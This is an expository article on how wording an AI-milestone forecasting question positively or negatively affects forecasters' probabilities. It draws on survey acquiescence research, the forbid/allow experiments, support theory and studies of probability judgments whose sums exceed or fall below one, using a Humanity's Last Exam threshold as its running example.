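# Question wording and yes/no polarity in forecasts of AI capability milestones

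## What it means to ask about an event or its negation

A binary forecasting question is a question about the future with two possible answers, Yes and No. The forecaster gives a probability of Yes, and later events settle which answer was right. Researchers, companies and governments use such questions to track milestones in artificial intelligence (AI), such as whether a system will pass a given test by a given year or do a given job without help. The question writer can ask for the probability that AI systems will reach a milestone or the probability that they will not, and this choice is the question's polarity.

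A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance of happening should give it a 30% chance of not happening, whichever question is asked. Whether forecasters are this consistent when they see only one of the questions has to be tested, and the answer affects how far published probabilities about AI can be taken at face value. There seems to be no published experiment that randomly assigned human forecasters to one of the two wordings of an AI milestone question, so much of the evidence has to come from neighbouring fields.

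### Questions, criteria and forecasters

A usable question needs resolution criteria, the rules for deciding after the resolution date whether the answer was Yes or No. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives every question a title, a body containing these criteria, and a resolution date. Good criteria name the source that will be used to decide the answer and cover awkward cases in advance. Without them, two forecasters can give different probabilities because they have different events in mind.

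Four kinds of forecaster answer such questions about AI. Experts recruited by survey organisations answer a fixed set of questions, and the organisations usually publish the median answer. Tournament forecasters work on sites such as Metaculus, where they can revise a probability while the question is open and receive a score once it resolves. Traders buy and sell contracts on prediction markets such as Manifold. If a contract pays $1 when the event happens and trades at 60 cents, the market's estimate of the event's probability is 60%. Language models read the question as text and return a number. Until 2024 they forecast poorly compared with people, according to Paleka and colleagues, who cite several papers from that year suggesting that the models could by then rival the human forecasts on these sites.

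The wording probably affects traders and panel members differently. A trader who thinks Yes costs too much can usually buy No in the same market, so traders see both sides of the question and can profit if the two prices don't match. A panel member normally sees only one wording and enters one number.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.60 scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 if the answer is Yes and (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 if it is No. A forecaster who gives 0.50 on every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for guessing.

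Calibration is the agreement, across a set of forecasts, between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of 20 questions. If 14 resolve Yes, her 70% forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If only 10 do, she has put too much probability on Yes at that level. No single question can show this, since a calibrated forecaster should expect three in ten of her 70% forecasts to resolve No.

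Good calibration does not require much knowledge. In a set where 40% of the questions resolve Yes, a person who answers 0.40 every time is perfectly calibrated but has an average Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 0.50. The 40% depends partly on the question writer's wording. If the writer had negated every question, 60% would have resolved Yes.

### A running example

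The following pair of questions is invented, and later sections return to it.

- A: "Will any model score at least 80% on Humanity's Last Exam by 31 December 2027?"
- Not A: "Will every model stay below 80% until then?"

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of expert-level academic knowledge and reasoning, with questions from mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. Scale AI, a data company that helped to build it, reports that the organisers first settled on 2,700 public questions, then reduced them to 2,500 after receiving outside feedback and removing questions whose answers could be found by searching.

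The best score on the exam on record in November 2026 appears to be 74.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2 using tools such as web search. Anthropic, the model's developer, reported the score on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, alongside 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, 65.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's release announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is dated 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ranked it second to Fable 5.2 on HLE-Diamond, a variant of the exam.

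The record is therefore 5.8 points below the threshold, with more than a year left. A well-informed forecaster might give A a probability far above the 60% assumed in the arithmetic below. The forecasts are invented too, chosen only because they are easy to add.

Even for a milestone this simple, the resolution criteria need to specify which leaderboard and which version of the exam count. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, an unofficial ranking by the video-call company, exists because Scale AI's official leaderboard leaves out tool use and because other lists mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only part. If the criteria counted only the official leaderboard, Anthropic's 74.2% would not be the score to beat. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's account of its methods, lists HLE-Diamond among its current tests and the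 original exam among its "Legacy Evaluations", so a question that relied on the firm for new scores on the original exam could end up without a source.

Traders have faced the same difficulty. Octagon AI's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?* summarises a prediction market on the exam. Its note for 20 May 2026 gives 44.7% as the highest reported score but, in the same sentence, gives 46.4% for another model.

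For the invented pair, the score must come from the full set of 2,500 questions, tools are allowed, and a developer's published figure is enough. A score of exactly 80% counts as reaching the mark. Both questions share these rules, so exactly one must resolve Yes, which makes them a complementary pair. If their rules differed, the questions would no longer be exact negations, and their probabilities would not have to sum to one.

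### The polarity gap

Write F(A) for the probability that a forecaster gives to A. Paleka and colleagues treat a forecaster in just this way, as a function F that takes in a question and returns a number between 0 and 1, and their check for negation is F(A) + F(not A) = 1. One of their examples is a forecaster who gives 0.5 to Trump's election as president and 0.7 to the election of someone else. The two numbers cannot both be right. The polarity gap measures how far such a pair misses:

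g = F(A) + F(not A) − 1

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.60 to A, "any model scores at least 80%", and, asked separately, 0.50 to its negation, "every model stays below 80%". The second answer implies a probability of 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 for A, so the same forecaster, with the same knowledge, has given one event two probabilities. The gap between them is g = 0.60 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.10. A positive gap means that the forecaster's two answers add up to more than 1, and a negative gap means that they add up to less.

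Incoherence makes a forecaster's Brier score depend partly on how the question is worded. A coherent forecaster who gives 0.60 to A and 0.40 to its negation gets the same score on either question, 0.16 if a model reaches the mark and 0.36 if none does. The incoherent forecaster gives 0.60 to A and 0.50 to its negation. If a model reaches the mark, she scores 0.16 if she was asked about A and 0.25 if she was asked about its negation. If none does, she scores 0.36 or 0.25, respectively.

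Betting gives another way to see the error. If she were willing to buy both contracts at her own probabilities, she would pay $1.10 for a pair that returns exactly $1. Paleka and colleagues build their main measure of inconsistency on this idea. They imagine a market maker who starts from the forecaster's probabilities and adjusts prices as people trade, and they compute the largest profit that a trader could secure whatever happens. For a question and its negation, with natural logarithms, the result is

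V = −2 log( √[F(A)(1 − F(not A))] + √[(1 − F(A))F(not A)] )

For 0.60 and 0.50, V is about 0.01, the paper's threshold for counting a pair as a failure. Like g, V is zero for a coherent pair, but it penalises errors near the ends of the scale more heavily. The pair 0.89 and 0.01, which the same paper uses to criticise simpler measures, also misses a sum of one by 0.10, but its V is about 0.06. V is larger here because the first answer implies an 11% chance that A fails, while the second implies a 1% chance. The polarity gap is easier to read and works well in the middle of the scale, but for very likely or very unlikely milestones the two implied probabilities are worth comparing directly.

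A single gap from one forecaster is weak evidence of a polarity effect. An election model may give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next, as Paleka and colleagues point out, and people's answers vary too. Such variation should raise the gap about as often as it lowers it, so a polarity effect shows up as an average gap that stays away from zero over many pairs or many people. In what survey researchers call a split ballot, random halves of a sample answer the two wordings, and the averages of the two halves replace F(A) and F(not A).

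A gap of zero also does not prove good judgement. Someone who gives 0.10 to A and 0.90 to its negation is coherent, but will still look wrong if a model passes 80% next spring.

### "Not", "below" and progress

Asking about the negation of an event is easily confused with using a negative word such as "not". "Will the best score not reach 80%?" and "Will every model stay below 80%?" ask for the same probability, but only the first contains a negative word. A forecaster who overlooks the "not" and answers 0.60 both to "will reach" and to "will not reach" gives probabilities that exceed 1 by 0.20 because of a reading error. The "stay below" wording avoids that error. An experiment that compares only "will reach" with "will not reach" cannot distinguish misreading from a real difference in how people judge the two outcomes.

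The progress outcome is the answer that means AI advanced, whichever way the question is worded. It can sit on either side.

| Question | A Yes means | A No means |
|---|---|---|
| "Will any model score at least 80%?" | Progress: a model reached the mark | No progress to the mark |
| "Will every model stay below 80%?" | No progress to the mark | Progress: a model reached the mark |

"No progress to the mark" means only that the mark is not reached. A best score of 79% at the end of 2027 would be a clear advance on 74.2%, but the second question would still resolve Yes.

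Asking about both an event and its negation helps distinguish optimism about progress from a bias towards answering Yes. An enthusiast who expects fast progress may give 0.80 to the first question and 0.20 to the second. These answers may be far too optimistic, but the gap is zero because optimism raises one answer exactly as much as it lowers the other. Someone biased towards Yes, perhaps by acquiescence (the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says), gives too high a probability to both, which makes the gap positive. The gap is therefore a poor measure of optimism about AI. In a survey that uses only the first wording, both biases raise the same answer, and the data can't separate them.

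### Other changes of wording, and what is at stake

Two questions about a milestone can differ in ways other than polarity. Survey teams also choose between fixed-years framing ("How likely is a score of 80% by the end of 2027?") and fixed-probabilities framing ("By what year is there a 50% chance of a score of 80%?"). A forecaster who answers 60% to the first question and 2029 to the second has contradicted herself, but this is not a contradiction over polarity, because neither question reverses the outcome. When the definition of the milestone changes, different answers need not be contradictory. A forecaster can sensibly give 0.60 to a score of 80% with tools and 0.30 to the same score without them. A question can also come with a list of options, such as five bands for the highest score, and the forecaster then has to divide the total probability among them.

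The two questions in a complementary pair have the same benchmark, date and rules, and forecasters answer them from the same evidence. Any difference between the implied probabilities, beyond noise, is therefore due to the wording.

The effect would be most visible in the headline number. In the running example, a survey organisation could report a 60% or a 50% chance of passing the mark, depending on which question it had asked, and few readers would see the questionnaire. Surveying more people would not help, because an error that respondents share does not average out. Adding more questions would not help either if they all took the form "Will AI reach ...?"

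Wording can also distort comparisons over time. Suppose one survey asks whether any model will reach the mark and gets a probability of 0.60, and a later one asks whether every model will stay below it and gets 0.50. Converting the second answer gives a 0.50 chance that a model will reach the mark, so expectations appear to have fallen by ten points, even though forecasters may not have changed their minds. Wording can also affect decisions that depend on a threshold. If a company has agreed to strengthen its security once forecasters put the chance of a milestone above 55%, it would act on the first survey but not the second.

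## The tendency to agree, and whether it reaches probability forecasts

Hill and Roberts (2022) use the survey researcher Jon Krosnick's definition of acquiescence in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*: "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content". If acquiescence affected forecasts as it affects survey answers, it would make the polarity gap positive.

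Most research on acquiescence concerns opinions, or beliefs about the present and the past. How far the findings apply to forecasts depends partly on why people acquiesce.

### Why people agree

One explanation is that respondents agree out of deference, because they think the interviewer has higher status or that contradicting a stranger is rude. If deference were the main cause, agreement should be most common when the interviewer is in the room, but the evidence doesn't fit this prediction well. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode to health services research* cites one study that found no difference between postal, face-to-face and telephone surveys, and others that found more acquiescence by telephone than face to face.

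Low effort may also explain the tendency to agree. Krosnick calls this satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* summarises a more detailed account by Knowles and Condon, in which people automatically accept a statement when they read it and only afterwards reconsider whether to reject it. Reconsidering takes effort, and people who lack the ability or motivation stop early, so they can agree with both a statement and its opposite.

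A third possibility is that someone who reads "Will X happen?" searches memory for reasons why X would happen, finds some, and so judges X more likely. The best evidence comes from *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, in which Payne, Sagara and colleagues asked some people for the chance that they would live to a given age and others for the chance that they would die by it. For ages from 55 to 95, people who got the "live to" question rated their chances of survival significantly higher. Across three studies with 2,300 respondents, their answers implied lives 7.38 to 9.17 years longer.

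The researchers also asked people to list their thoughts while they considered the age of 85. The Russell Sage Foundation, which funded the study, reports in its summary, *Life Expectancy Predictions*, that the "live to" question prompted more thoughts about living and fewer about dying. The thoughts were also more positive, and this raised the estimates.

These explanations don't apply equally to forecasting. An anonymous forecaster on a website has nobody to be polite to, and one who competes for a good score has a reason to make the effort. But a selective memory search could still mislead a diligent expert who sees only one wording.

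### Fifty-three statements and their opposites

Hill and Roberts ran six surveys between 2016 and 2021. The three American samples had 794, 1,992 and 2,055 respondents, and the three Chinese samples had 1,109, 1,025 and 1,058. The questions covered conspiracy theories, political rumours and plain facts such as economic growth, and many came from earlier studies.

For each question, the researchers wrote a second version in which agreeing meant the opposite. A computer randomly chose which version of each question each person saw, for example "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" or "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". Answering "true" to the first or "false" to the second counted as believing in the endorsement, and "don't know" counted as not believing in it. Without acquiescence, the two versions should give the same percentage of believers, apart from sampling error.

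They rarely did. On 52 of the 53 questions, Hill and Roberts found more belief in a claim when respondents could express it by agreeing. Some of the larger American differences were these:

| Claim | Believed it, original wording | Believed it, reversed wording |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI director told Congress about new Clinton emails | 64% | 22% |
| The new emails changed his view that Clinton should not face charges | 44% | 11% |
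| Trump refused to say whether he would concede if he lost | 53% | 32% |
| Candidates should accept a narrow defeat | 80% | 52% |

The only exception, by 12.5 points, was a claim that American officials planned the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hill and Roberts suspect that they negated it badly. Their reversed version was that officials had tried to prevent the attacks, and a person can reject both claims. Similarly loose negations could explain the other differences too, so the researchers dropped 18 questions with doubtful negations. Answers to all of the remaining 35 still leaned towards agreement.

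Their model of the bias is simple. Let Y* be the belief that a person would report without acquiescence, and let δ be her acquiescence. Then

Y(original) = Y* + δ and Y(reversed) = Y* − δ,

where both answers measure belief in the original claim. The midpoint of the two averages estimates the true level of belief, and half the difference estimates δ. For the FBI director's message to Congress, the midpoint is 43%, so the original wording overstated belief by 21 points, or about half. With probability answers, the difference between the two versions is exactly the polarity gap, so g = 2δ. The midpoint is only right if acquiescence is equally strong in both versions. Hill and Roberts say that they have not tested this.

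The average bias was 6.8 points in the American samples and 11.5 in the Chinese ones. If "bias" here means δ, as in the model, the results from the two wordings differed by about 14 and 23 points, respectively. Many of the Chinese questions were about American conspiracy theories, and Hill and Roberts suggest that unfamiliarity made respondents more inclined to agree.

Hill and Roberts found that acquiescence was more common among very conservative and very liberal people, the young, and people with less education or weaker numerical skills. The findings on ideology and age look fairly solid because they recur across the nine conspiracy and health statements with separate estimates. However, *Clusters of cultures*, a study of family values across Europe, cites earlier evidence that older people acquiesce more. The finding on numerical skill is weaker because only two of the nine estimates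 are clearly different from zero.

Differences between groups in the tendency to agree can look like differences in belief. Among widely reported fake news stories, the link between a person's ideology and belief in stories that suited it was 45% weaker when the wording was reversed. A survey comparing AI enthusiasts with sceptics could mislead in the same way if one group agreed more readily.

### "Forbid" and "allow"

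The best-known experiment on opposite wordings gave a result that acquiescence cannot explain. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported a split ballot that asked half of the respondents whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* recounts that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. Acquiescence predicts the reverse, because supporting the ban means answering "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. At most 25% said yes to "allow", so the two yes shares total at most 79%.

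Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the comparison in the 1970s, and other researchers tried it in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The results varied widely. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a large American survey, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it, but the gap on interracial marriage was 13 points.

Bregje Holleman pooled the experiments since 1940 in *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (1999, online 2010). On average, people said "no" to "forbid" more often than they said "yes" to "allow". The mean effect was quite large, but the effect varied greatly between experiments.

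The two verbs are logical opposites, but their tones are not. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's view that "forbid" made the "implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". "Allow" can suggest approval. Someone who dislikes both the speeches and a ban can therefore say "no" to each question without feeling inconsistent. Holleman's later experiments, in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'. An explanation for the forbid/allow asymmetry*, support this kind of explanation, in which people hold similar attitudes under both wordings but translate them differently into a yes or a no.

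The experiment changes the verb as well as the direction of the question, so it cannot isolate the tendency to agree. That tendency may be present but too weak to overcome the harshness of "forbid". Milestone questions could have a similar problem. Some forecasters might hesitate to answer yes to "Will AI developers fail to reach 80%?" simply because it sounds like a criticism, unlike "Will every model stay below 80%?"

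### From surveys to forecasts

The argument that acquiescence also distorts AI forecasts has four premises:

1. People lean towards affirming statements.
2. A request for a probability works like a request to agree.
3. Expertise, scoring and incentives do not remove the lean.
4. The lean is large enough to matter.

If any one of them is false, the conclusion does not follow.

### Do people lean towards affirming statements?

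For factual statements, the result on 52 out of 53 questions is strong evidence. Older results are similar but less uniform. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reviews several such studies. One of them, by Falthzik and Jolson, compared statements like "unit pricing is beneficial" with "unit pricing is not beneficial". For seven of the twelve statements, people agreed with the positive version more often than they disagreed with the negative one.

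Kamoen and colleagues' results count against a general tendency to agree. They ran twelve split-ballot experiments in Dutch, each asking about 200 people to rate a text using 13 pairs of opposites such as "clear" and "unclear". On five pairs, readers were more inclined to reject the negative word than to accept the positive one. For example, they rated a text as 0.59 points more personal on a roughly seven-point scale when asked how "impersonal" it was than when asked how "personal" it was. *"I don't know": The effect of question polarity on no-opinion answers* says studies have regularly found this preference for rejecting negative wordings since the 1940s, even when the negative word is a plain "not".

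The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. People may avoid calling a text impersonal because that would be criticizing somebody's work, but saying that the Chinese currency fell in 2015 doesn't criticize anyone. A question about a benchmark score is closer to the currency question, so a lean towards affirming seems more likely there, though loaded words can reverse it.

### Does a request for a probability work like a request to agree?

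The tendency to agree may not affect probability forecasts, because a scale from 0 to 100 has no "agree" option. A respondent who wants to avoid thinking still has to pick a number, and 50 is an easy one to pick.

Hill and Roberts tested this, though not with questions about the future. In several of their surveys, they asked respondents how likely a statement was to be true, from 0 to 100. In the instructions for the 2016 survey, 1 meant almost certainly false, 50 totally unsure and 99 almost certainly true. The statements covered 16 facts, most of them about quantities and thresholds, such as that GDP growth in 2015 was above, or below, 6.5%, or that the US economy added more, or fewer, than 45,000 jobs in a given month.

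Hill and Roberts found that the two versions differed by 9 to 27 points in China and by 6 to 46 points in the United States, always in the direction of affirming the statement. These differences correspond to polarity gaps of 0.09 to 0.27 and 0.06 to 0.46. Most of these pairs don't contain a "not" that a hurried reader could miss, and they closely resemble the pair "at least 80%" and "below 80%".

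In the same appendix, Hill and Roberts report "little difference" between the true and false versions of statements in the 2016 American survey, which used Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform for paid online tasks. The largest American gap, on proposed cuts to food stamps, came from a survey of 2017–18. Hill and Roberts don't explain why the samples differ, so it would be a mistake to treat 46 points, or even 20, as typical of probability questions.

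The life-expectancy experiments partly fill the gap in subject matter, since they asked for probabilities of a future event and its complement. The average answers also added up to more than 100%. But the experiments asked about people's own deaths, a subject more likely than most to affect what comes to mind.

Laboratory findings are a stronger objection than the missing "agree" option. In *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments* (1993), judgments of complementary events were "essentially additive" under all conditions, meaning they summed to about one. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* (2000) reports the same for many studies in various domains. If that were true of every probability question, the survey findings would not apply to forecasts.

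A numerical scale does not guarantee protection against answers that lean toward the outcome a question names. Hill and Roberts, and Payne and colleagues, both found exceptions. These exceptions do not prove that the cause is acquiescence in the ordinary sense, because a respondent who thinks mainly of reasons for the named outcome would give the same numbers without any urge to agree.

### Do expertise, scoring and incentives remove the lean?

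Payment did not remove the tendency to agree in Hill and Roberts's surveys. Their 2016 respondents could win ten cents a round, under a scoring rule that gave them the best chance of winning if they reported their real beliefs. The later American survey with the 46-point gap used the same kind of bonus. But the sums were tiny, and the 2016 respondents had only 20 seconds to answer, so the results are poor evidence about a forecaster who spends an evening on one question.

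After their first answer, respondents read news headlines about the fact and answered again. The gap between the versions then grew on 11 of 12 Chinese items but shrank on five of seven American ones, according to estimates in the appendix.

Scoring gives forecasters a reason to be accurate, but the Brier score penalises a small lean very lightly. Suppose that an event has probability p and a forecaster reports p + δ. Her expected score is

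p(1 − p − δ)² + (1 − p)(p + δ)² = p(1 − p) + δ².

A forecaster's lean toward agreement worsens her score by δ², where δ is the size of the lean. A lean of 5 percentage points worsens it by 0.0025, on a measure where always answering 50% scores 0.25. She would need a great many resolved questions to notice the difference. She also could not tell from her score that wording was the cause unless she had answered questions of both polarities.

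No published study seems to have measured acquiescence among trained forecasters. The nearest evidence concerns coherence more generally. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) compared superforecasters, the top 2% of participants in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, with ordinary forecasters and undergraduates. The superforecasters tied with or beat the other groups on every standard, including coherence. The coherence tasks tested skills such as updating on new evidence and choosing informative tests, but none compared the probability of an event with that of its negation. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) presents a questionnaire on how well people understand and apply the rules of probability, and cites evidence that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate.

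The best forecasters therefore probably have smaller polarity gaps than the public, but the evidence is much less reassuring about professionals in general. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* reviews research in which people given statistical information systematically violated the rule that complementary probabilities sum to one, and describes such errors as especially troubling in professionals whose judgments inform important decisions.

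AI researchers who answer surveys may be closer to those professionals than to superforecasters. They know the subject well, but knowing how benchmarks work doesn't give them practice at estimating probabilities. Many answer once, receive no score, and are asked about a milestone decades away, so they won't get feedback soon. On this premise, the evidence supports expecting a weak tendency to agree, or perhaps none, in a tournament and a stronger one in an unscored expert survey.

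### Is the lean large enough to matter?

Suppose a panel in the running example really believes the milestone has a 55% chance, and has the average American bias of 6.8 points. It would give about 62% to "any model scores at least 80%" and about 52% to "every model stays below 80%", which implies a 48% chance of reaching the mark. The panel would therefore seem to expect the milestone under the first wording but not under the second.

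The size of the bias is the least certain part of that calculation. Hill and Roberts often asked about things that respondents had never looked up, such as the value of a fine on a Chinese company, and people who have no idea may be the most willing to agree with a statement. A panel of specialists knows more and should show less bias, but specialists are still uncertain because nobody knows next year's benchmark scores.

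The size of the polarity gap also depends on whether it is calculated from means or medians. If one respondent in five gives 80% to whichever outcome the question names, and everyone else gives 50% to both versions, the mean is 56% for each version, a polarity gap of 0.12, but the median is 50% for each and the gap is zero. Hill and Roberts report averages. Organisations that survey AI experts usually publish medians, which would hide the effect if a minority caused it, but not if most respondents shared it.

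A tendency to agree would matter most in forecasts of unlikely events. Hill and Roberts point out that acquiescence matters more when few people hold a belief, because false agreement then makes up a larger share of the total, and similar arithmetic applies to small probabilities. If a panel really thinks a milestone has a 2% chance, a lean of 3 percentage points toward yes raises its forecast to 5%, two and a half times as much. The same lean would raise a forecast of 50% to 53%, a change that would matter little to most readers.

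## How people judge an event against its complement

Acquiescence would raise a forecaster's probabilities for both an event and its negation, regardless of how much she knew. Psychologists who study probability judgment have mostly started instead with the reasons a person can find for each outcome and how she turns those reasons into a number. Some of their accounts imply binary complementarity, meaning that the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to one. Others imply sums above or below one, depending on how much evidence the person has.

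### Support theory

The best-known account is support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994). Suppose that exactly one of two hypotheses, A and B, is true. A person who has to judge A assesses how strongly the evidence seems to favour each of them. Call these strengths, which cannot be negative, the support for A and for B. Her probability for A is its share of the total:

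P(A,B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A is the focal hypothesis here, the outcome that the question names. If the question names B instead, the two change places:

P(B,A) = s(B) / (s(B) + s(A))

Both fractions have the same denominator, and their numerators add up to it, so the two probabilities sum to one. In the running example, a forecaster might have support of 3 for "some model reaches 80%" and 2 for "every model stays below 80%". She gives them probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5, so her polarity gap is zero. If she then reads more about the exam and both numbers double, her answers stay the same. The equation assumes that only the balance of the evidence matters, and later experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

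The derivation also assumes that each outcome has the same support whether a question names it or the forecaster has to describe it to herself. In support theory, support belongs to a description of an event, and two descriptions of the same event can have different support. The question "Will any model score at least 80%?" doesn't state the alternative, so the forecaster has to supply it, perhaps as "no, they won't get there". If that description has more or less support than "every model stays below 80%" has when a question names it, the two probabilities might not sum to one.

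Suppose instead that the wording changes the support. Reading "stay below 80%" makes the forecaster think of ways progress could stall, which raises her support for that outcome from 2 to 3. She still gives 3/(3 + 2) = 0.60 to "reaches 80%" when a question names that outcome, but she now gives 3/(3 + 3) = 0.50 to "stays below". Her answers sum to 1.10, as in the invented forecasts of 0.60 and 0.50. The life-expectancy experiments, in which "live to" and "die by" brought different thoughts to mind, seem to be a real case of this. Support theory therefore predicts a zero gap only when the change of wording doesn't affect the support for either outcome.

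Support for a hypothesis may also depend on the alternative it is compared with. *Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments* describes an experiment in which people judged how likely a cyclist was to win a simulated race. Under the theory, support for one hypothesis is independent of support for its rival, but the judgments systematically violated this assumption. The finding matters less for a milestone and its negation, since each has only one rival, but it is a reason not to treat support as a fixed quantity.

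### Why sums exceed one with three or more options

People's judged probabilities for three or more options usually sum to more than one. According to support theory, this happens because people tend to give a category that combines several possibilities, such as "something else", less support than they would give its parts if the question listed them. Tversky and Koehler call listing the parts "unpacking". They found that the judged probability of the focal hypothesis rises when that hypothesis is unpacked and falls when the alternative is unpacked.

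A person judging one of three equally strong options, each with support of 1, should compare it with the combined support of 2 for the other two. If she groups those two as "something else" and gives the group support of only 1.5, she assigns the first option a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.40. If she judges each option this way, her three probabilities sum to 1.20.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Donald Redelmeier and colleagues reported an experiment in which 52 physicians each judged the probability of one of four mutually exclusive outcomes for the same patient. The average probabilities for the four outcomes summed to 164%. In a later survey, *Medicine in words and numbers*, respondents judged three cases, each with two named diagnoses and a remainder category, and their estimates summed to more than 100% in every case. This happened whether they answered in numbers or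 in words, and the excess was larger when the remainder was split into a longer list.

A yes/no milestone question has only two answers, but one answer can cover several different outcomes. "Every model stays below 80%" covers a future in which progress slows, one in which developers stop reporting scores on the exam, and one in which the best score stops at 79%. Listing these in the question would probably raise the forecast for the negation without changing what counts as a Yes.

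### Sums below one

The judged probabilities of two options usually sum to about one, but not always. In 1999 Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz reported sums below one in *Superadditive Probability Judgment*. They asked students, 80 in each experiment, to compare pairs of quantities they knew little about. Some questions asked for the probability that A exceeds B, and others for the probability that B exceeds A. If the answers were complementary, they would average .50 across both directions, but the means were .423, .466 and .451.

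Doubling a mean gives the sum for an event and its complement, so these results correspond to sums of about 0.85, 0.93 and 0.90. The gaps from 1 are −0.15, −0.07 and −0.10, whereas acquiescence predicts sums above 1. When the question named both outcomes, the mean rose to .503.

The medians did not show the effect because about a third of the answers were exactly 50%, so published medians could hide a gap.

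Macchi and colleagues compared statements of the form "A exceeds B" and "B exceeds A", which are both affirmative and have different subjects, rather than a statement and its literal negation. "Reaches 80%" and "stays below 80%" have the same subject, so a forecaster considers the same facts about the same models in either case. That could lead forecasters to neglect one side less, though the experiments can't show whether it does.

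Macchi and colleagues use "superadditive", the term in their title, for sums below one, whereas McKenzie (1998), in *Taking Into Account the Strength of an Alternative Hypothesis*, uses it for sums above one.

### Giving the other outcome too little weight

Probabilities for an event and its complement that sum to less than one would make sense if people focus mainly on the outcome the question names. A student with no reason to think A is larger gives "A exceeds B" a low probability. Asked about "B exceeds A", she has no reason to believe that either, so she gives another low probability. She mistakenly treats a lack of evidence for A as evidence against it, even though she has just as little evidence for B.

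If that explanation is right, the same habit should push sums above one when there is plenty of evidence on both sides. One simple formula with this property is

P(A) = s(A) / [s(A) + w·s(B) + (1 − w)·K]

where w is the weight that the person gives to the outcome that the question does not name, and K is the amount of support that she regards as ordinary. With w = 1 the formula reduces to support theory. With w below 1 she partly replaces the actual strength of the other outcome with K, a standard that has nothing to do with the case.

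With w at 0.5 and K at 2, if both outcomes have support of 4, she gives each one a probability of 4/(4 + 2 + 1) = 0.57, and the sum is 1.14. If both have support of 1, she gives each one 1/(1 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.40, and the sum is 0.80. When the two outcomes have equal support, the sum is above one if that support is greater than K and below one if it is less than K.

In 2001 a group of psychologists revised support theory's equation so that the focal hypothesis and its alternative could count differently. In their experiments, the probabilities people gave a hypothesis and its alternative sometimes summed to more than one and sometimes to less. They also asked people to rate the evidence for and against various propositions, then used the old and new equations to predict judged probabilities from the ratings. The new equation was more accurate, both when the same people gave the ratings and probabilities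 and when different people did. Its greater flexibility gave it an advantage in this comparison, but some revision seems necessary because the old equation always produces a sum of one from the same pair of ratings.

People may neglect the alternative because they confuse two properties of evidence. *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory* distinguishes the balance of evidence (which outcome it favors) from its weight (how far it justifies any conclusion). More evidence for one outcome shifts the balance against the other, but it need not reduce the justification for believing the other. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a person can assign a degree of belief of 0.2 to each of two exclusive outcomes and leave the remaining 0.6 unassigned to either. A forecaster who reports justification instead of probability would therefore give an event and its complement numbers that sum to less than one.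 This can't explain sums above one, because the theory doesn't allow degrees of belief in two exclusive outcomes to total more than one.

In Narens's (2003) more general mathematical theory, an event has one strength when it is the event being judged and another when it is part of the context for judging something else, so the judged probabilities of two exclusive events need not sum to one.

### Two invented illnesses

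McKenzie's experiments show most clearly that the same people can give sums far above one and far below it. He taught students to diagnose two fictitious illnesses, puneria and zymosis. One group learned to tell patients with puneria from patients with zymosis. The other group learned each illness separately, by comparing patients who had it with patients who did not. McKenzie then told everyone that each new patient had exactly one of the two illnesses.

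The training affected what people treated as evidence. If coughing is equally common in both illnesses, someone who has learned to distinguish them knows that a cough doesn't help her choose. But a person who learned about each illness separately knows that puneria patients cough and that zymosis patients cough, so a cough raises her confidence in whichever illness the question names.

In the third experiment, 75 students gave probabilities from 1 to 99 for 16 patients, first for one illness and then for the other. For a patient with all four possible symptoms, the two probabilities summed to about 100% among students who had learned the illnesses together and 159% among those who had learned them separately. For a patient with no symptoms, the sums were again near 100% in the first group but 27% in the second. The second group's gaps (the sum minus 1) were about +0.59 and −0.73.

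A belief that a patient could be healthy does not fully explain the second group's answers. It would explain the 27%, with the missing probability going to "neither illness", but not the 159%. At the end of the experiment, 36 of the 37 students in that group also said that each patient had had one illness and not both.

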